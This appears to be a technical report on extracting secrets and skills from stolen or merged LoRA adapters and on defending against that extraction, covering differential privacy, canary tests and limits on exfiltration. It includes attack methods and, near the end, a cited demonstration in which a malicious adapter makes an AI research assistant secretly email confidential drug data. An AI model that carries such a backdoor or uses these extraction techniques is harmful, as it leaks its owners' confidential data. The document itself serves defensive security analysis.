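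The control was the same test with a different skill's adapter. A method that really reads the adapter should recover almost nothing of the original document from the wrong one.

| Method | Runs the adapter | Instructions recovered | With the wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar known document | No | 26.9% | Not reported |
| Instruction writer | No | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Soft-prompt writer | No | 22.7% | 22.5% |
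| Executing Writer, adapter only | Yes | 38.7% | 1.5% |
| Executing Writer, adapter and text | Yes | 43.7% | 1.3% |

In the control, the soft-prompt writer did just as well with the wrong adapter, so its weights-only score of 22.7% came from what skill documents have in common and from the text it received as extra input. Swadha and colleagues estimate that its learned channel passed on about one bit of information from the adapter for a 1,000-token document, while picking one of 11,000 skills would take 13.4 bits. The instruction writer's score did depend on the adapter.

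Retrieving the most similar known document scored 26.9%, higher than any method that wrote a document from the weights. But seven of the test documents had near-copies in the collection. On the other 30, retrieval fell to 15.3%, while the Executing Writer still recovered 37% to 40%. A compartment's documents are unpublished, so 15.3% is the better guide to what a thief would recover by retrieval.

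Even in the best recovered documents, 39% of the statements were not supported by the original, and a thief would have no easy way to tell which. A second judge model put the Executing Writer's recovery at around 60%, but it gave every method a higher score than the first judge did, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Recovery was much higher from recitation adapters, which Swadha and colleagues trained to print their documents word for word. Without further training, the Executing Writer recovered 72% to 80% of the key instructions at rank 16 and 92% at rank 64. All of these adapters could recite their documents exactly when given the right trigger, so rank 16 was enough to store the text, and the higher rank made it easier to read. On 41 skills from an outside benchmark, recovery at rank 64 was 90% to 93%. A model given these recovered documents gained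 85% to 91% as much on related tasks as it did when given the originals.

A thief can therefore recover a stored document without knowing its opening or the prompt that would trigger it, so an owner has less reason to feel safe when free sampling finds nothing. But each adapter in the study held one skill document, and the Executing Writer had learned the usual form of such documents from thousands of examples. A compartment adapter may hold thousands of letters, contracts and reports. To recover one of them, a thief would also need a way to choose which document to ask for, which the study did not test.

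### Working out a method from behaviour

A research group may want an adapter to apply its confidential methods without quoting the documents that describe them. Swadha and colleagues simulated this with behavioural adapters for the 41 outside skills. For each skill, a model answered about 240 requests with that skill's document in the prompt. They then trained an adapter to give the same answers without the document in the prompt, so the document itself was never a training target.

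The Executing Writer recovered only 1% to 2% of the ordinary instructions from these adapters. The wrong adapter scored 8%, because many of the documents share standard wording. The writer failed partly because it had been trained only on adapters made from whole documents. A writer trained on 45 behavioural adapters did slightly better on eight new ones, at about 7% compared with 1% for the wrong adapter, but it mostly memorised its training documents. Training on several hundred adapters might give a better result.

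The behavioural adapters still carried the skills. When attached to the base model with no document, they provided 47% to 58% of the improvement that the original documents gave. A thief with the base model could therefore use a stolen research method without being able to read it.

The thief can also try to work out the method by experiment. Swadha and colleagues built an agent that runs the base model with and without the adapter, looks for differences in behavior, and writes instructions that would make the base model act like the adapted one. They tested it on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it on a shelf. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, won 25% of the test games on its own and 81% with the adapter.

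After one session, the agent's instructions raised the base model's success rate to 58%, which is 58% of the adapter's gain. In a longer version, the agent could test its drafts on practice games over five rounds, and it used a stronger model to write the instructions. This version recovered 71% of the gain. Taken alone, these figures suggest the agent extracted most of the skill from the adapter.

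The controls do not support that conclusion. An agent that studied the wrong adapter still wrote instructions that recovered 48% of the gain in one session. In the longer version, an agent with no adapter recovered 75%, slightly more than the agent that had one. The agent could work out how to play a household game from the game itself, so it needed little from the adapter.

Studying the right adapter did help when its behaviour was arbitrary. One adapter converted commands for starting a program into configuration files, following conventions that nobody could guess, such as a fixed project name. Instructions written by an agent that studied this adapter produced exactly the right file in 21% of cases, compared with none for the wrong adapter. On a task of sorting support tickets by an invented rule, the scores were 87% with the right adapter and 65% with the wrong one. When Swadha and colleagues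 trained ALFWorld adapters to take one odd extra step, such as checking the inventory just before winning, the agent's instructions stated the correct rule in 10 of 12 sessions.

A behavioural adapter therefore protects the wording of a document much better than the method it describes. If the method is what any competent specialist would do, a thief learns little from the adapter that they could not work out themselves. But a thief who watches the adapter work can discover a laboratory's unusual order of steps or private rule for rejecting samples, and these details are more likely to be the real secret.

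Exact details are harder to recover. In the configuration task, the agents' instructions did almost as well as the adapter on logging settings, but poorly on settings with several numbers or nested parts. On health checks, for example, the adapter got 70% right and the instructions 8%. A thief might therefore learn that a protocol includes an extra heating step but not the correct temperature. If the thief also has the base model, they could still ask the adapted model to plan the experiment and see what temperature it gives.

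### Finding substitute training data

A different kind of attacker looks for public text that would affect the model in much the same way as the secret documents. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker has the weights from before and after fine-tuning, knows how the owner trained the model, and has a large collection of public text but none of the secret data.

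The method uses each text's gradient, which shows how a training step on that text would change the weights. The attacker looks for a set of public texts whose gradients add up to a change in the direction of θ − θ₀, where θ₀ is the original weights and θ is the final weights. The attacker adds texts one at a time, because taking those with the best individual scores would select many near-duplicates. For classification tasks, the attacker also uses the fine-tuned model to label the texts.

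Morris and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 medium after it had learned to sort news articles into four categories. They selected 1,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a new model on them. It reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% using randomly chosen passages and 88% using the real training data. On a task with 14 categories, accuracy was 60% with the selected passages, 40% with random ones and 88% with the real data.

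These results measure how useful the selected texts are for training, not how closely they match the secret ones. When Morris and colleagues applied the method to Llama models fine-tuned on web documents, a model trained on the selected texts predicted similar documents much better than one trained on random texts. But the selected texts were hardly any closer than random ones to the real training data in vocabulary or meaning. The attack could help a competitor copy a general skill, but it would not find an account number or an unpublished result that appears nowhere in the public collection.

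However, the collection might contain some of the real training data. When Morris and colleagues increased the real data's share of the collection, the selected texts came closer to the real data. This could matter for the drug research team whose choice of published papers is confidential. Morris and colleagues did not report a test on LoRA, and their method uses only the gradient of the model's last layer, which adapters often leave unchanged. In that case, an attacker would have to use other layers.

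Researchers have come closer to reconstructing private training data when the data are images. In *Risks When Sharing LoRA Fine-Tuned Diffusion Model Weights* (2024), Yao considered an attacker who has the weights of a fine-tuned image generator but neither the private images nor the prompts used with them. Yao trained a network to generate images from the weights, and they showed the same people as the private images. The result does not carry over easily to text, because a slightly wrong face may still be recognisable but an account number with one wrong digit is useless.

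### What an adapter is worth without its base model

Most of these methods need the base model, but they need it for different reasons.

| Method | What the thief needs besides the adapter | What the thief can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics (Rane) | Labelled adapters to compare with | The broad domain, unreliably |
| W2T (Han and colleagues) | Labelled adapters for the same or a closely related base model | Some features of the training data |
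| Instruction writer (Swadha and colleagues) | The base model's output layer, and many documents with matching adapters | Subject words and about 22% of the instructions |
| Activation differences (Minder and colleagues) | A working base model | The subject, and sometimes details |
| Diff Mining (Kocher and colleagues) | Logits with and without the adapter | Words related to the subject |
| Executing Writer (Swadha and colleagues) | A working base model, and many documents with matching adapters | 39% to 44% of the instructions, or over 90% from some recitation adapters |
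| Comparing behaviour (Swadha and colleagues) | A working base model | A description of how the adapter acts |
| Substitute data (Morris and colleagues) | The original weights, the training settings and a public text collection | Public texts that teach a similar skill |

Methods that read only the adapter's weights still depend indirectly on the base model. The instruction writer uses the base model's output layer to turn directions into words, so a thief without any part of the base model could not use it in the same way. W2T and the matching network must learn from labelled adapters, which normally require the base model to make. A thief who steals a whole store might already have some labels, for instance if the files carry department names. Other customers of the same model supplier could train as many labelled adapters as they like.

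The base model also makes the evidence easier to read. Swadha and colleagues looked for the odd extra step in their ALFWorld adapters by translating the weights into words. The word for the step ranked first, but so did most of the game's other commands, and the same happened with an adapter without the extra step. When they ran the model and compared activations at a layer they chose after seeing the results, the right word ranked first only for the adapter that had learned the step.

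A thief without the base model might try to move the adapter to a different one. Swadha and colleagues point out that an adapter trained for Qwen does not load on Llama, because it depends on the weights and tokenizer of its own base model. Written instructions do move between models. In their ALFWorld experiment, one set of instructions that an agent wrote by studying a Qwen adapter raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate from 5% to 55%. But the agent had to run the Qwen model to write them, which a thief without that model cannot do.

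Transferring the adapter directly to another model would also require some knowledge of the original base model. The same direction can mean different things in two models, and the adapter file contains only the correction, with no description of what its directions mean. A thief who knows nothing about the base model would find this difficult, but that does not prove it impossible.

Protection is probably weaker if the private model is a modified version of a public one. An organisation might take an open Llama model, fine-tune it on general company documents and use the result as its base. Adapters for the private version would then fit the public version's matrices, so the thief could attach one and test it. Han and colleagues found that W2T worked almost as well on adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 after training only on adapters for version 1.4, so closely related models can share a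 good deal of structure. Minder and colleagues could still identify the fine-tuning when they compared the final model with a version from before its chat training. Neither group attached an adapter to a related model, but before release the owner can attach the adapter to the public version and repeat the canary tests.

If the base model is truly private, someone who has only the adapter file therefore cannot use the compartment's skills, query the adapter or run the strongest methods for recovering text. They may still learn the compartment's broad subject, especially if they can get labelled adapters for comparison.

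This protection depends on the thief not having the base model. Every server that answers questions from an adapter must also have the base model, so a thief who breaks into one may be able to take both. The base model is a far larger file, which may make the theft easier to notice. But a thief who takes only the adapter can keep it in case the base model leaks later. If that happens, every adapter already stolen becomes readable, even if the owner has since retrained their own copies on a new base.

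If the base model is open-weight, the thief can immediately use every method in the table that their other resources allow. They can also train as many comparison adapters as they need on their own documents. The owner then has to rely on securing the adapter file and limiting what it holds.

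## Training an adapter so that it gives less away

An owner trains a compartment adapter so that cleared users can get the compartment's secrets from it. A thief who attaches the stolen adapter to the base model runs the same model as those users, so it will answer any question for the thief that it answers for them. The owner can therefore only remove information that the cleared users do not need.

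In many compartments, that tradeoff is worthwhile. Staff who ask an adapter how to price a contract need the pricing rules, but not the client's name from an old contract, the account number at the foot of a letter, or the exact wording of either document. The owner can remove these details with little loss. The pricing rules have to stay because they are the reason for having the adapter, so a thief who takes it can use them too. Similarly, an adapter that helps a research group plan experiments around an unpublished finding will help a thief do the same.

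### Cleaning the data

The most reliable protection is to leave a secret out of the training data. If staff already look up account numbers in a database, the adapter does not need to hold them, and the database will give more accurate answers.

Replacing names with placeholders is less reliable. Segal and colleagues point to attacks that reconstruct redacted names from the surrounding text with high accuracy. A letter about "[NAME], the only heart surgeon in [TOWN]" may still identify the surgeon to someone who knows the region. If the context identifies a person, the owner has to remove or rewrite the passage.

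The next step is to remove repeats, since Zhang and colleagues could recover most customer records in full when the training data held three copies of each, but none when it held only one. Removing duplicate files is easy, but it misses an account number that appears in fifty different letters, so the owner should also search for long numbers, names and passages that recur across documents.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, compared removing duplicates with adding privacy noise, though only on adapters for image generators. They scored how closely generated pictures resembled the training pictures. For faces generated with Stable Diffusion 1.5, removing duplicates lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.53 and left picture quality unchanged. Privacy noise lowered it to 0.62 and slightly reduced quality. On cartoon characters, noise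 lowered the score a little more than removing duplicates did, but again reduced quality.

### Epochs, rank and placement

Extra epochs have much the same effect as extra copies, and ten epochs were enough to make Ran and colleagues' best membership test almost perfect. The owner of a behavioural adapter can end training when the loss on held-out documents stops falling without making the adapter much less useful, but a recitation adapter may need the extra passes to recall its documents correctly.

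The way training software arranges short examples can also affect how much an adapter memorises. When Segal and colleagues joined name-and-number entries into sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, their LoRA adapters memorised too little to test the attacks properly, so they had to switch to sequences of 25 tokens. They mention this only as a detail of their set-up and do not report how well the adapters trained on long sequences worked, but an owner could try long sequences at almost no expense.

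Bossy and colleagues' higher-rank adapters copied far more text but were no more accurate, so the owner should start with a low rank and raise it only if the adapter fails on questions that cleared users ask. In Ran and colleagues' tests, leaving the adapter off some MLP matrices or using very high dropout also made it harder to detect whether a text was in the training data, with a small to moderate loss of performance.

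### Choosing what the adapter learns to output

How much text a thief can recover probably depends most on whether the owner trains a recitation adapter or a behavioural one. Swadha and colleagues recovered most of the document from some recitation adapters but almost nothing from behavioural ones, which still gave about half the benefit of the original documents. Even with a behavioural adapter, the owner needs to check the training answers, because a model that writes them with the documents in its context may copy names and numbers into them.

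An owner who can write a rule that scores the answers can also use reinforcement learning with GRPO. In Tan and colleagues' test, this method stored none of the planted secrets.

If the owner has to train on the documents themselves, they can leave some tokens out of the loss. The model still processes these tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. A method called Goldfish Loss does this with randomly chosen tokens. When the adapted model later generates the passage, it must predict each omitted token without having been trained on it, and a wrong prediction can make the rest of the output diverge from the original. The same tokens must be left out in every copy of the passage and every epoch, or the model will learn them from another pass. Segal and colleagues note that Goldfish Loss reduces word-for-word memorisation but gives no formal guarantee. It also does little to protect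 a fact that the thief can extract in different wording.

### Adding privacy noise

Differential privacy does give a guarantee. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, M the training procedure, and S any set of adapters that training could produce. Training is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.1, so the presence of one record makes any outcome at most about 10% more likely. At ε = 8, the factor is 2,981. The guarantee covers everything that a thief could compute from the file, so it holds against someone with the weights and unlimited time.

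The usual method changes ordinary training in three ways:

1. **Clip.** The software computes a separate gradient for each record and limits its length to a fixed value C, by multiplying the gradient g by min(1, C/‖g‖). With C = 0.1, an ordinary letter's gradient of length 0.08 stays as it is, while an unusual record's gradient of length 2 shrinks to 0.1.
2. **Add noise.** The software adds up the clipped gradients in a batch and adds a random number to every entry of the total. The noise has a standard deviation of σC, where σ is a setting, so it is large enough to hide what any one record could have contributed. The software then updates the adapter.
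3. **Count epsilon.** Every update reveals a little about the records in it. A formula calculates the total ε from σ, the share of the data in each batch and the number of updates. More epochs therefore require more noise for the same ε. Owners usually choose ε first and let the software find σ.

The definition also limits how accurate any membership test can be. If a record is equally likely to be in or out of the training data, the best possible success rate is e^ε/(1 + e^ε), ignoring δ. This is 52.5% at ε = 0.1, 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8, so at ε = 8 the guarantee by itself barely limits membership tests.

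The privacy guarantee is much more informative about extraction. Suppose one record contains a random eight-digit number. A thief who stole an adapter trained without that record would have a one in 100 million chance of guessing the number. At ε = 8, including the record can raise that chance to at most 2,981 in 100 million, or 0.003%, plus δ. The same limit applies to cleared users, so private training suits an adapter that learns from patterns across many documents but defeats the purpose of one that has to recall facts found in a single document.

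### How private adapters stand up to attacks

In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested private training on open models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In their main experiments, they adapted Pythia 1B with rank-8 LoRA and with full fine-tuning, and aimed for similar validation losses. They used some datasets that were unlike the base model's original training data (chat dialogues and German Wikipedia) and some that came from the same sources (books, code and emails).

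The two attackers use different reference models. One has only the base model, and the other has also trained a shadow model in the same way as the target, on different documents from the same dataset. The figures are average membership AUCs.

| Attacker's reference | Training data | Method | No noise (ε = ∞) | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Unlike original data | LoRA | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
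| Base model | Unlike original data | Full fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Base model | Like original data | LoRA | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Base model | Like original data | Full fine-tuning | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Shadow model | Unlike original data | LoRA | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Shadow model | Unlike original data | Full fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Shadow model | Like original data | LoRA | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
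| Shadow model | Like original data | Full fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

A thief who steals an adapter and downloads its base model can run the first attack, which ε = 8 reduced almost to guessing. A former member of the compartment, who may have similar documents, could do better by training a shadow model. LoRA leaked less than full fine-tuning at ε = 8, but this protection did not hold for every model. On Pythia 1.4B, the shadow attack on LoRA adapters at ε = 8 had an AUC of 0.81 on dissimilar data and 0.98 on similar data. Marek and colleagues conclude that effective protection needs an ε of about 0.1 or less.

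Some scores at ε = 0.1 are higher than the guarantee should allow. Full fine-tuning had an AUC of 0.75, although the 52.5% limit also applies to AUC. Either the training did not meet its guarantee or, more likely, the attack detected something other than membership. For example, the member and non-member texts may have differed, or the shadow model may have trained on some of the non-members. The shadow results at ε = 0.1 therefore probably overstate the leak.

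To test extraction, Marek and colleagues attached random ten-token canaries to 1% of the training records. At ε = 0.1, exposure was about 1.44 bits, which is the chance level. They report that LoRA resisted extraction even without privacy noise. Their test ranked each canary against 256 others, so it could not have measured exposure above about 8 bits.

*Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (Du, Liu and Cao, 2025), an earlier study, found the opposite for LoRA without noise. Du, Liu and Cao planted the sentence "The secret code is hzdh0831" in 0.25% of 36,718 training texts, or about 92 of them. After ordinary LoRA training or full fine-tuning, GPT-2 models output the code when prompted, and exposure reached the highest value the test could measure. A likely reason for the difference is that this study repeated one canary, while Marek and colleagues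 drew a new random canary for each record.

Private training greatly reduced both exposure and membership leakage in Du and colleagues' experiment, even at ε = 50. On GPT-2 XL, the AUC of the SPV-MIA attack without noise was 0.978 for full fine-tuning and over 0.8 for LoRA, and with noise it fell to about 0.58 for both. Lowering ε further made little difference. Some attacks published since are stronger than SPV-MIA, so a low AUC here is only moderate evidence of safety.

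Du and colleagues also tested prefix-tuning and P-tuning, two kinds of adapter that add trainable vectors to the model's input or layers instead of correcting its matrices. Without noise, both leaked less than LoRA, with AUCs of about 0.6. Adding noise made prefix-tuning much worse at predicting text, especially on the larger model, and harmed LoRA and full fine-tuning less.

The two studies disagree about which method gives the better balance, with Du and colleagues favouring full fine-tuning and Marek and colleagues favouring LoRA. On computer code at ε = 8, Marek and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.60 for LoRA and 0.83 for full fine-tuning when both methods predicted new text equally well. Both studies judged usefulness mainly by how well the model predicts new text. Neither tested whether it still answers questions that depend on one particular document, where the definition implies the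 greatest loss of usefulness.

### Separate adapters and repeated secrets

If an owner trains twenty adapters at ε = 1 each, on compartments that share no records, the total for any record is still ε = 1 rather than 20, even if a thief takes them all. Removing a document from its compartment changes the training of only one adapter, so the other nineteen reveal nothing more about that document.

Epsilons do add up when several adapters learn from the same record. If the owner trains a combined adapter for users with two clearances, its ε adds to that of the original adapter. If the owner retrains a compartment adapter on the same documents every month, the total ε after a year could reach 12 for a thief who finds all the old versions. Deleting old versions therefore strengthens the guarantee against later thefts.

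A secret that appears in several records has weaker protection. To compare a dataset containing k such records with one containing none, remove them one at a time. Each removal can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of e^ε, so k removals can change it by e^(kε). The guarantee for the secret is kε. Fifty reports that all describe the same research insight give the following limits:

| ε for one record | Best possible membership success, one record | ε for 50 records | Best possible success, whole group |
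|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50.5% | 1 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1 | 73% | 50 | almost 100% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 400 | almost 100% |

The allowance for failure, δ, also grows. At ε = 0.1, it is about 1,400 times as large for 50 records as for one, so a δ of one in 100,000 becomes about 1.4%. Even an adapter that meets the strict standard of ε = 0.1 could therefore reveal the insight almost completely without breaking its guarantee.

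The definition of a record can weaken the guarantee in the same way. Marek and colleagues joined their texts together, cut them into pieces of 256 tokens, and counted each piece as a record. A letter of 1,280 tokens would span at least five records, so a stated ε of 8 would be 40 or more for the whole letter. The owner should count each document as one record, or all the documents about one client if the aim is to protect the client.

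These guarantees limit the worst case, and actual leakage can be much lower. In Du and colleagues' experiment, 92 copies at ε = 50 give a group guarantee of ε = 4,600, which is too weak to be useful, yet exposure still fell sharply. Clipping probably helped by limiting the effect of each copy. This result for an arbitrary code may not apply to an insight that explains the results in fifty reports, because learning the insight helps the adapter predict all fifty reports and new ones, and private training is designed to keep such patterns.

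When fifty reports share one insight, the owner can treat them as a single record and clip their combined gradient. The stated ε then covers the insight, but the adapter can learn very little of it. In a compartment devoted to a single discovery, the whole dataset would be one record, and differentially private training could teach the adapter almost nothing. Deleting the repeats works better for a repeated account number, but the owner cannot delete an insight from fifty reports without removing what the reports are about.

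### Combining models trained on separate halves

Segal and colleagues propose a defence that is applied when the model answers. They split the training data into two halves, fine-tune a model on each, and combine the models so that the service gives a token an unusually high probability only if both models do. If a client's number appears in only one half, the service should not give it an unusually high probability, because the other model was not trained on it.

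For each token it generates, the service first divides every candidate token's probability by the geometric mean of all the probabilities. The resulting relative probabilities stop a very high value for one memorised token from making the two models look different on every other token. The service then smooths each fine-tuned model's values by keeping the relative probabilities of the ten tokens that account for most of its difference from the base model and replacing the rest with the base model's values. Next, it takes the lower of the two models' values for each token. If one model gives the digit 7 a relative value of 50 because it memorised the number, and the other gives it 1.5, the service uses 1.5. Finally, it rescales the results to add up to 1.

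The method provably keeps a token's relative probability in the combined model to at most e^k times its value in either smoothed model, where k depends on the context. On mathematical abstracts, k was below 0.004 in 99% of contexts, which allows an increase of about 0.4%. Without smoothing, the corresponding k was 0.98, which allows an increase of about 170%. Segal and colleagues use this result to limit how much an attacker can learn from the service's answers, under further assumptions about the attacker's reference model.

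In the experiments, the average exposure of canaries inserted three times fell from 28 bits to 1.4, the level expected by chance. The attack on ten-digit numbers recovered 73% of them from an unprotected model and less than 0.1% from the combined model. With LoRA, the attack recovered an average of 9.8 digits without the defence and 0.4 with it. Ordinary text was harder to protect. Given part of a mathematical abstract from the training data, the attack predicted the next token correctly 84% of the time without the defence and 46% with it, compared with 38% for unseen abstracts.

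Accuracy on unseen text did not fall, but the service has to run three models for every token. The method also loses facts that appear in only one half of the data. This is desirable for a stray password, but it also means that a cleared user who needs a particular client's number will not get it.

The guarantee requires that at least one model was never trained on the secret or anything equivalent to it. If the owner divides fifty reports at random, both models will almost certainly learn the insight that the reports share. Segal and colleagues suggest putting similar documents in the same half. That would restore the protection but also keep the insight from cleared users.

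This defence does not protect against theft of the files, because they contain two ordinary adapters and a thief can attach either one alone. An owner could try training a third adapter on the combined model's answers and deleting the first two, but Segal and colleagues did not test this.

### Checking the finished adapter

The owner can still edit the adapter after training. Yu and colleagues split an adapter's correction into simple components and weaken those that are poorly aligned with the main directions in the base model's weights. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this lowered the similarity score for cartoon characters from 0.76 to 0.57 and improved picture quality. The method needs no training data, but they tested it only on images. In a text adapter, the weakened components might hold the facts that users need.

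Whatever methods the owner uses, they should repeat the canary and membership tests on the exact file they plan to release. A stated ε does not replace these tests. Marek and colleagues report AUCs of 0.59 and 0.77 for LoRA on German Wikipedia under different training settings, both at an ε of 8. As references, the owner should use both the base model and a shadow adapter that was not trained on any of the test documents.

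If the owner assigns documents to the training and test sets at random and the AUC is clearly above the theoretical limit of e^ε/(1 + e^ε), either the training or the test contains a mistake. At ε = 0.1, an AUC of 0.6 on a few thousand documents would be enough reason to stop the release.

The usual canaries do not test whether an adapter leaks an insight spread across many documents. To test for this, the owner can invent a finding, describe it in different words in 50 made-up reports, and add these to a trial version of the training data. If the trial adapter reveals the finding when asked about the subject, a thief could probably get real findings the same way. Cleared users could too, so the owner should also use the same questions to test the adapter's usefulness, and decide for each kind of secret whether its value to those users justifies storing it in a file that someone could copy.

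## How an adapter can be taken and what stands in the way

A compartment adapter has to hold whatever its cleared users need, so after training the owner must keep it away from everyone else. Someone without clearance could copy the file, recover the adapter from a model the owner merged it into, or query it enough to train an imitation on its answers. Each route needs its own defence, and some controls that AI companies use for large models work only because those models are large.

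### Copying the file

An adapter usually exists in more places than its owner realizes. Training software often saves intermediate versions, backup systems copy the finished file, and every server that answers from the adapter needs it on disk or in memory. The software company Red Hat points out in a 2026 article on malicious adapters that developers also attach adapters to proposed code changes, build them into software packages and distribute them through cloud storage. A thief needs only one of these copies, and an intermediate version from late in training may reveal nearly as much as the final one. Because copying leaves the original in place, the owner may never discover the theft.

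A large model's file size helps protect it from theft. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the company guards the weights of Claude Opus 4, mainly against non-state attackers. The May 2025 announcement of these measures mentions more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights and a restriction that allows only approved programs to run on company computers.

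Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A thief must either send data for a long time or exceed the usual rate, and security staff can block the transfer when they notice it. Anthropic called these limits preliminary and expected to lower them until even an attacker who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to get the weights out unnoticed. In a later review of its safety policy, Anthropic wrote that the overall standard had proved feasible and it had kept improving the safeguards.

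Limits on transfer speed protect a smaller file less because it takes less time to copy. The transfer time in seconds is the file size in megabytes times eight, divided by the speed in megabits per second. The table assumes the limits hold a thief to 1 Mbit/s, which is slow for a modern connection.

| What the thief sends | Size | Time at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model | 5 MB | 40 seconds |
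| Rank-16 adapter for the same model | 80 MB | 11 minutes |
| Rank-64 adapter for the same model | 320 MB | 43 minutes |
| One hundred rank-16 adapters | 8 GB | 18 hours |
| The 7-billion-parameter model | 14 GB | 31 hours |
| A very large model | 1 TB | 93 days |

If security staff take an hour to respond to an alert, they will probably be in time to stop the theft of the 14 GB model but not of the 80 MB rank-16 adapter. Sending the adapter out may not even trigger an alert, since staff often send files of that size for ordinary reasons.

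A lower limit would not solve this. To make the 80 MB file take 93 days to transfer, the owner would have to lower the limit to 80 bits per second, or about ten characters of text per second. A model that writes 50 tokens per second for one user already sends about 1,600 bits per second, so the service could not deliver its answers.

The thief may also be able to shrink the file. Red Hat's example adapter has 8.8 million parameters and takes up 35 MB, or four bytes per parameter. Storing it at two bytes per parameter would halve its size. Tan and colleagues measured at most 3.4 bits of memorised data per adapter parameter, so even in a 16-bit file, most of the space isn't used for memorised data. A 4-bit version of the rank-16 adapter would take up 20 MB and could be transferred out in under three minutes, if it still worked well enough to be useful.

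Bandwidth limits still help when a thief wants the whole store. Sending a hundred adapters takes 18 hours, more than half as long as sending the base model, so the owner might catch the transfer partway. But the thief could send the most valuable adapters first.

For a single adapter, controlling where data can go is more useful. A server that answers questions usually needs to send data only to the gateway that relays its answers, so the owner can block every other destination, and this works for a file of any size. An intruder who controls the server could still hide the adapter in the answers, but at 1,600 bits per second this would take more than four days. Anthropic reports that setting its limits forced it to work out how data leaves its systems, and an adapter owner would benefit from doing the same.

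The owner should also keep fewer copies. Red Hat recommends storing adapters in a private registry or access-controlled storage, and the owner can add Anthropic's rule that two people must approve any access. The rule stops a dishonest administrator from exporting a file alone. It adds little work, because staff rarely have a good reason to take an adapter out of the system.

Some of Red Hat's other advice addresses malicious adapters rather than stolen ones. In its demonstration, an adapter from an untrusted source made an AI research assistant secretly email confidential drug data to an outside address. Signing each approved adapter and checking its digital fingerprint would reveal a replaced file but wouldn't prevent copying. Red Hat also warns about a setting in vLLM, a widely used program for running models, that lets anyone who can reach the server's interface attach an adapter while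 the server is running. The setting is off by default and should stay off. If it were on and the server could read several compartments' files, an intruder might attach an adapter that the gateway would have blocked and then query it.

### Recovering an adapter from merged weights

Even after an owner merges an adapter into the base model, anyone with both the original and the merged weights can recreate the adapter by subtraction.

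Vasani, FitzGerald and colleagues (2025), in *PHLoRA*, describe a general method. They developed it to save money, because one server can hold many adapters more cheaply than many complete models. For each matrix, they calculate the change

D = W(fine-tuned) − W(base)

and then use singular value decomposition, which writes D as a sum of simple components:

D = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each component has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, and the components are ordered from strongest to weakest. The first r components give the closest possible rank-r approximation to D. To store this approximation as a LoRA adapter, Vasani and colleagues multiply each u and v by the square root of its σ, then use the scaled u vectors as the columns of B and the scaled v vectors as the rows of A. They need no training data or further training.

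They use energy, the sum of the squared strengths of D's components, to measure how much of D survives. If D had four components with strengths 6, 3, 2 and 1, its total energy would be 36 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 50. Keeping only the first two would preserve 45, or 90%.

A merged LoRA adapter is an easy case for this method. The change is (a/r)BA, which has at most r components, so for a rank-16 adapter in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, at least 4,080 of the 4,096 component strengths are zero before rounding. The thief can therefore identify the rank and keep nearly all of the change. They will not recover the owner's original A and B, but the product has the same effect on the model. Rounding during the merge may lose a little of the change, but the merged model has lost it too.

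Vasani and colleagues tested a harder case, in which full fine-tuning had changed every weight freely. They used three sizes of Amazon's Nova models. The table shows some of their results on TAT-QA, a set of questions about tables and text, and MedMCQA, which has medical exam questions. The percentages in brackets are the energy kept.

| Model and measure | Full fine-tuning | Extracted at rank 32 | Extracted at rank 64 |
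|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro, TAT-QA accuracy | 85.0% | 83.5% (44%) | 84.1% (52%) |
| Nova Lite, MedMCQA accuracy | 63.4% | 64.1% (35%) | 64.3% (44%) |
| Nova Pro, TAT-QA accuracy | 89.4% | 88.0% (42%) | 89.0% (50%) |
| Nova Pro, TAT-QA exact match | 62.5% | 55.2% (42%) | 58.0% (50%) |

The extracted adapters performed nearly as well as the full models, even though they were missing about half or more of the energy. An owner therefore cannot rely on full fine-tuning to stop a thief from making a compact copy of a skill.

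The results are much weaker evidence about secrets. The base models scored close to zero on both tests because the prompts did not specify the answer format. Much of what fine-tuning added may have been that format, which is easy to keep in a few components. Exact-match scores on Nova Pro fell by several points, so dropping the weaker components may have lost some detail. Nobody in this study planted canaries and tried to recover them from the extracted adapters, which would be the relevant test for a fully fine-tuned model that holds account numbers.

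Merging an adapter into the base model can help a thief, because the merged file is a complete working model even if the base model is private. A thief who takes several merged files may also be able to isolate an adapter. Suppose the owner stores one model for people cleared for compartments A and B, and another for people cleared only for B. If the system merges adapters by simply adding their corrections, the thief can subtract the second file from the first to get the adapter for A, without having the original base model.

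A merged model's larger size offers some protection, because 14 GB takes longer to move than 80 MB. This fails if an intruder can subtract the base model's weights inside the owner's network and send out only the result. The owner can make that harder by allowing only approved programs on machines that hold merged weights. Otherwise, merged files need the same access rules as the adapters they contain, and deleting an adapter after merging it removes only one of the copies.

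### Copying an adapter's behaviour through queries

A thief who cannot reach any file may still be able to imitate the adapter by sending the service many questions and training their own adapter to give the same answers.

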